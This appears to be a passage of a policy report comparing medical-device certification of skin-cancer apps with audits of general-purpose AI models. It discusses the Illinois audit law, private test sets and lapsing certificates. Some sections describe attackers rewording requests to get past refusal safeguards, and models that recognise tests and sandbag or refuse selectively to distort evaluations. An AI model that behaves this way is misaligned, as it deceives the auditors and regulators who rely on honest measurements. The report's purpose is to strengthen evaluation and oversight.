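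### What an Illinois auditor will look for

The Illinois law is the closest American equivalent to a notified body's review, but the two differ greatly. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

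A chatbot that wrongly reassured thousands of people with melanoma would not meet this definition. Each missed melanoma is a separate case, and none involves a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. An auditor could therefore report full compliance for a model that fails badly on dark skin. This isn't a defect in the law, because lawmakers had different dangers in mind, but it means a clean audit isn't evidence that the model's medical advice is sound.

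The auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks. That section requires companies to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set them. A company could therefore choose lenient thresholds and keep to them perfectly, and notified bodies face the same limit.

In other respects, the public will learn more than it does about a certified skin app. The auditor's report must describe the audit's method, list the participants and any conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, just as device makers choose and pay theirs.

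The developer can black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Illinois officials may therefore see no more than the public does. A European authority, by contrast, can demand a skin app's entire file, though the public sees none of it.

Finding auditors may also be hard. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* raises this problem with the Illinois law, which at least requires auditors to have relevant experience and bars financial ties. The Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the gap is real because two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different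 quality.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a government office license the auditors, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte. DLA Piper (2026) says these auditors would judge adequacy as well as compliance, which would go further than Illinois does. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would also restrict the states for three years. If Congress passed the bill soon, the Illinois audits might never begin.

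### Certifying applications instead of models

Regulators could certify each application built on a general-purpose model rather than the model itself. A mole checker has a purpose, a population and a reference standard, so every part of conformity assessment applies to it. EU law already works this way for medical products.

Recent amendments to the AI Act put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Parliament's summary. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes an exception for AI covered by product laws such as medical device law. If OpenAI sold a mole checker, it would therefore still have to satisfy the device rules.

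Assessing each application separately duplicates work when many applications share one model. If the model tends to miss melanoma on dark skin, ten mole checkers built on it may all have the same fault, and ten assessors would each need to find enough rare cases to notice. It would take less work to test the model once and give the results to every company that builds on it. Those companies would then test only what they had added. They would also need warning before the model changed, because a certificate issued for an application running on the old model would mean little for the new one.

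Certifying applications also misses dangers that involve no application. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a thief could steal a model's weights, or staff could use an unreleased model that has fewer safeguards than the public one. An audit of a single product would reveal neither. They are right about these dangers, but auditing a company is a poor way to find out how accurate its products are. TÜV Rheinland audited the implant maker PIP's quality system for years without discovering what was in the implants. It makes sense to audit companies for security and safeguards against misuse, but to test each application for accuracy.

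### Certificates that name a version and lapse

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each certificate should state the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model. The certificate would automatically become invalid if any of these changed significantly. For an application such as a mole checker, it should also describe the people in the test.

A lapsing certificate would have prevented the odd situation in which skin-app declarations from before May 2021 stay valid until the end of 2028. But it could be impractical for a product that changes constantly. If a company made an important change every four weeks and retesting took two weeks, its certificate would be valid only half the time. There is also no agreement yet on which changes are important.

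Companies could keep a tested version available for customers who need one, such as hospitals, while other users get the latest model. Automatic tests could also shorten the wait. Desai mentions AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. That may be too slow for models that change monthly, but it is better than a single test before sale.

Someone also has to confirm that the public is using the certified version. Users can check which version of an app is installed on their phone, but they can't inspect a chatbot's model on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop statistical signatures, meaning patterns in a model's answers that identify it, and check the public product against them.

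### Authorisation that widens with evidence

The British proposal for learner plates on medical AI could apply to a chatbot's individual abilities. General-purpose models often reach hundreds of millions of people within days, so it is usually too late to restrict the model itself. A regulator could instead let a chatbot rate moles only for patients of clinics that record the final diagnosis. Everyone else who sent a photograph would get advice on when to see a doctor. Once the evidence was good enough, the company could offer ratings more widely.

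Moving to the next stage should require a set number of confirmed melanomas rather than a set number of users, because 1,000 cases might include about 30 melanomas in a clinic but only one among ordinary users.

Staged authorisation is much weaker protection against rare disasters. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of contributing to one would get through a year without incident 99% of the time. A model with ten times that risk would still do so 89% of the time. A first year without incident is therefore almost no help in telling the two models apart, and a regulator that took it as proof of safety could remove the restrictions from the riskier one.

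### Test sets the company has never seen

A private test set, like the one a public laboratory could keep for skin apps, matters even more for general-purpose models, because developers train them on vast amounts of text and pictures from the internet. Any published test may end up in the training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the questions before.

Keeping a test private is also harder with a chatbot, because the assessor has to send the photographs to the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on them. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that would later show whether a model had trained on the test. A more secure option is to run the model in a sealed computing environment where the company can't see the test and the assessor can't copy the model. OpenMined, Anthropic and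 the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

Regulators could adopt private test sets sooner than the other proposals. A set of photographs of biopsied lesions from many skin types would work for both skin apps and chatbots, and chatbots could be tested without first settling whether they are legally medical devices. The main work would be collecting the photographs, getting patients' consent and replacing the set from time to time.

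### Misuse is not an error rate

Patients don't choose melanomas that an app will miss, so its average accuracy over many patients is useful to all of them. But people who want to misuse a model look for whatever makes its safeguards fail. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with a dangerous weapon. A sensitivity of 99% would be excellent for detecting melanoma, but someone who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting an answer from the chatbot. Attackers also share the wordings that work, and the success rate may then be close to 100% for anyone who uses them.

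An assessor of safeguards therefore has to search for failures as a determined attacker would. The result is a statement about effort, such as "six specialists failed to get round the safeguards in three weeks". This can be valuable, but unlike a measured sensitivity it has no margin of error, and a cleverer attacker can get round the same safeguards the next day.

Assessors also have no ethical equivalent of a biopsy for the worst kinds of misuse. They cannot find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by letting people make one, so they have to rely on substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. Brundage and colleagues add that even the questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish. Outsiders may therefore have to trust the assessor, whereas they can read exactly how researchers tested SkinVision.

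### Models that recognise a test

A skin classifier performs the same calculation on a test photograph as on a user's. It can pick up accidental clues, such as surgical ink, but it cannot deliberately treat assessors differently. A general-purpose model, however, can sometimes work out from a question's wording that the question is probably part of a test. Brundage and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, among the behaviours that may invalidate an evaluation.

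A model's ability to recognise tests can distort a result in a way that more testing won't fix. Suppose a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of test requests as tests and refuses all of those. The assessor would measure a rate of 2%. With 10,000 test requests, the margin of error would be only about 0.3 percentage points, but the measured rate would still be one-fifth of the rate in ordinary use.

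In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Researchers had already found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Assessors of AI models can likewise make their tests look like ordinary use, or compare the results with samples of real conversations if privacy rules allow it.

Auditors can also look inside the model. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from a review lasting a few weeks to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception by the company. They expect auditors to use access to the model's internal workings to investigate sandbagging from the second level. The top two levels were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

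### Would certification lock in weak standards?

Some people oppose certifying general-purpose models for now because the tests are immature. A standard written today might require the wrong things, and companies would work towards passing it instead of making their models safer. Standards also tend to take years to change, while models change within months. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports, for example, that the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI missed their original target of 2025 and were still in development. Rules can also discourage improvement, as the transition period in the device rules does by giving makers of older skin apps a reason to leave a weak classifier alone.

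Brundage and colleagues reply that the law should set the goals and let auditors keep changing the methods. An independent body would inspect the auditors' work and could take away their accreditation. They model this body on the board that has overseen auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Several of them work for organisations that carry out AI evaluations or might sell audits, so they have an interest in a large auditing industry, but their plan includes a way to punish bad auditors.

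The reply addresses the problem of outdated tests better than the problem of vague goals. The old device directive also set general goals and left the methods open, and a maker could meet it with a small study of pale-skinned patients. Auditors paid by their clients may interpret a general goal generously, and an oversight body would see only some of the cases.

A duty to publish results would stay useful for longer than a pass mark. If regulators had required a sensitivity of 80% for melanoma in 2020, that figure might look far too low by 2030, and makers would have had little reason to exceed it. A requirement to publish sensitivity for each skin type, with the number of cancers each figure is based on, would be just as useful in 2030, and nobody would have to decide in advance how good a model has to be. Some dangers still need a limit that no company may cross, particularly where a single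 failure could kill many people. Without one, each company will go on setting its own, as the White House Accord allows.
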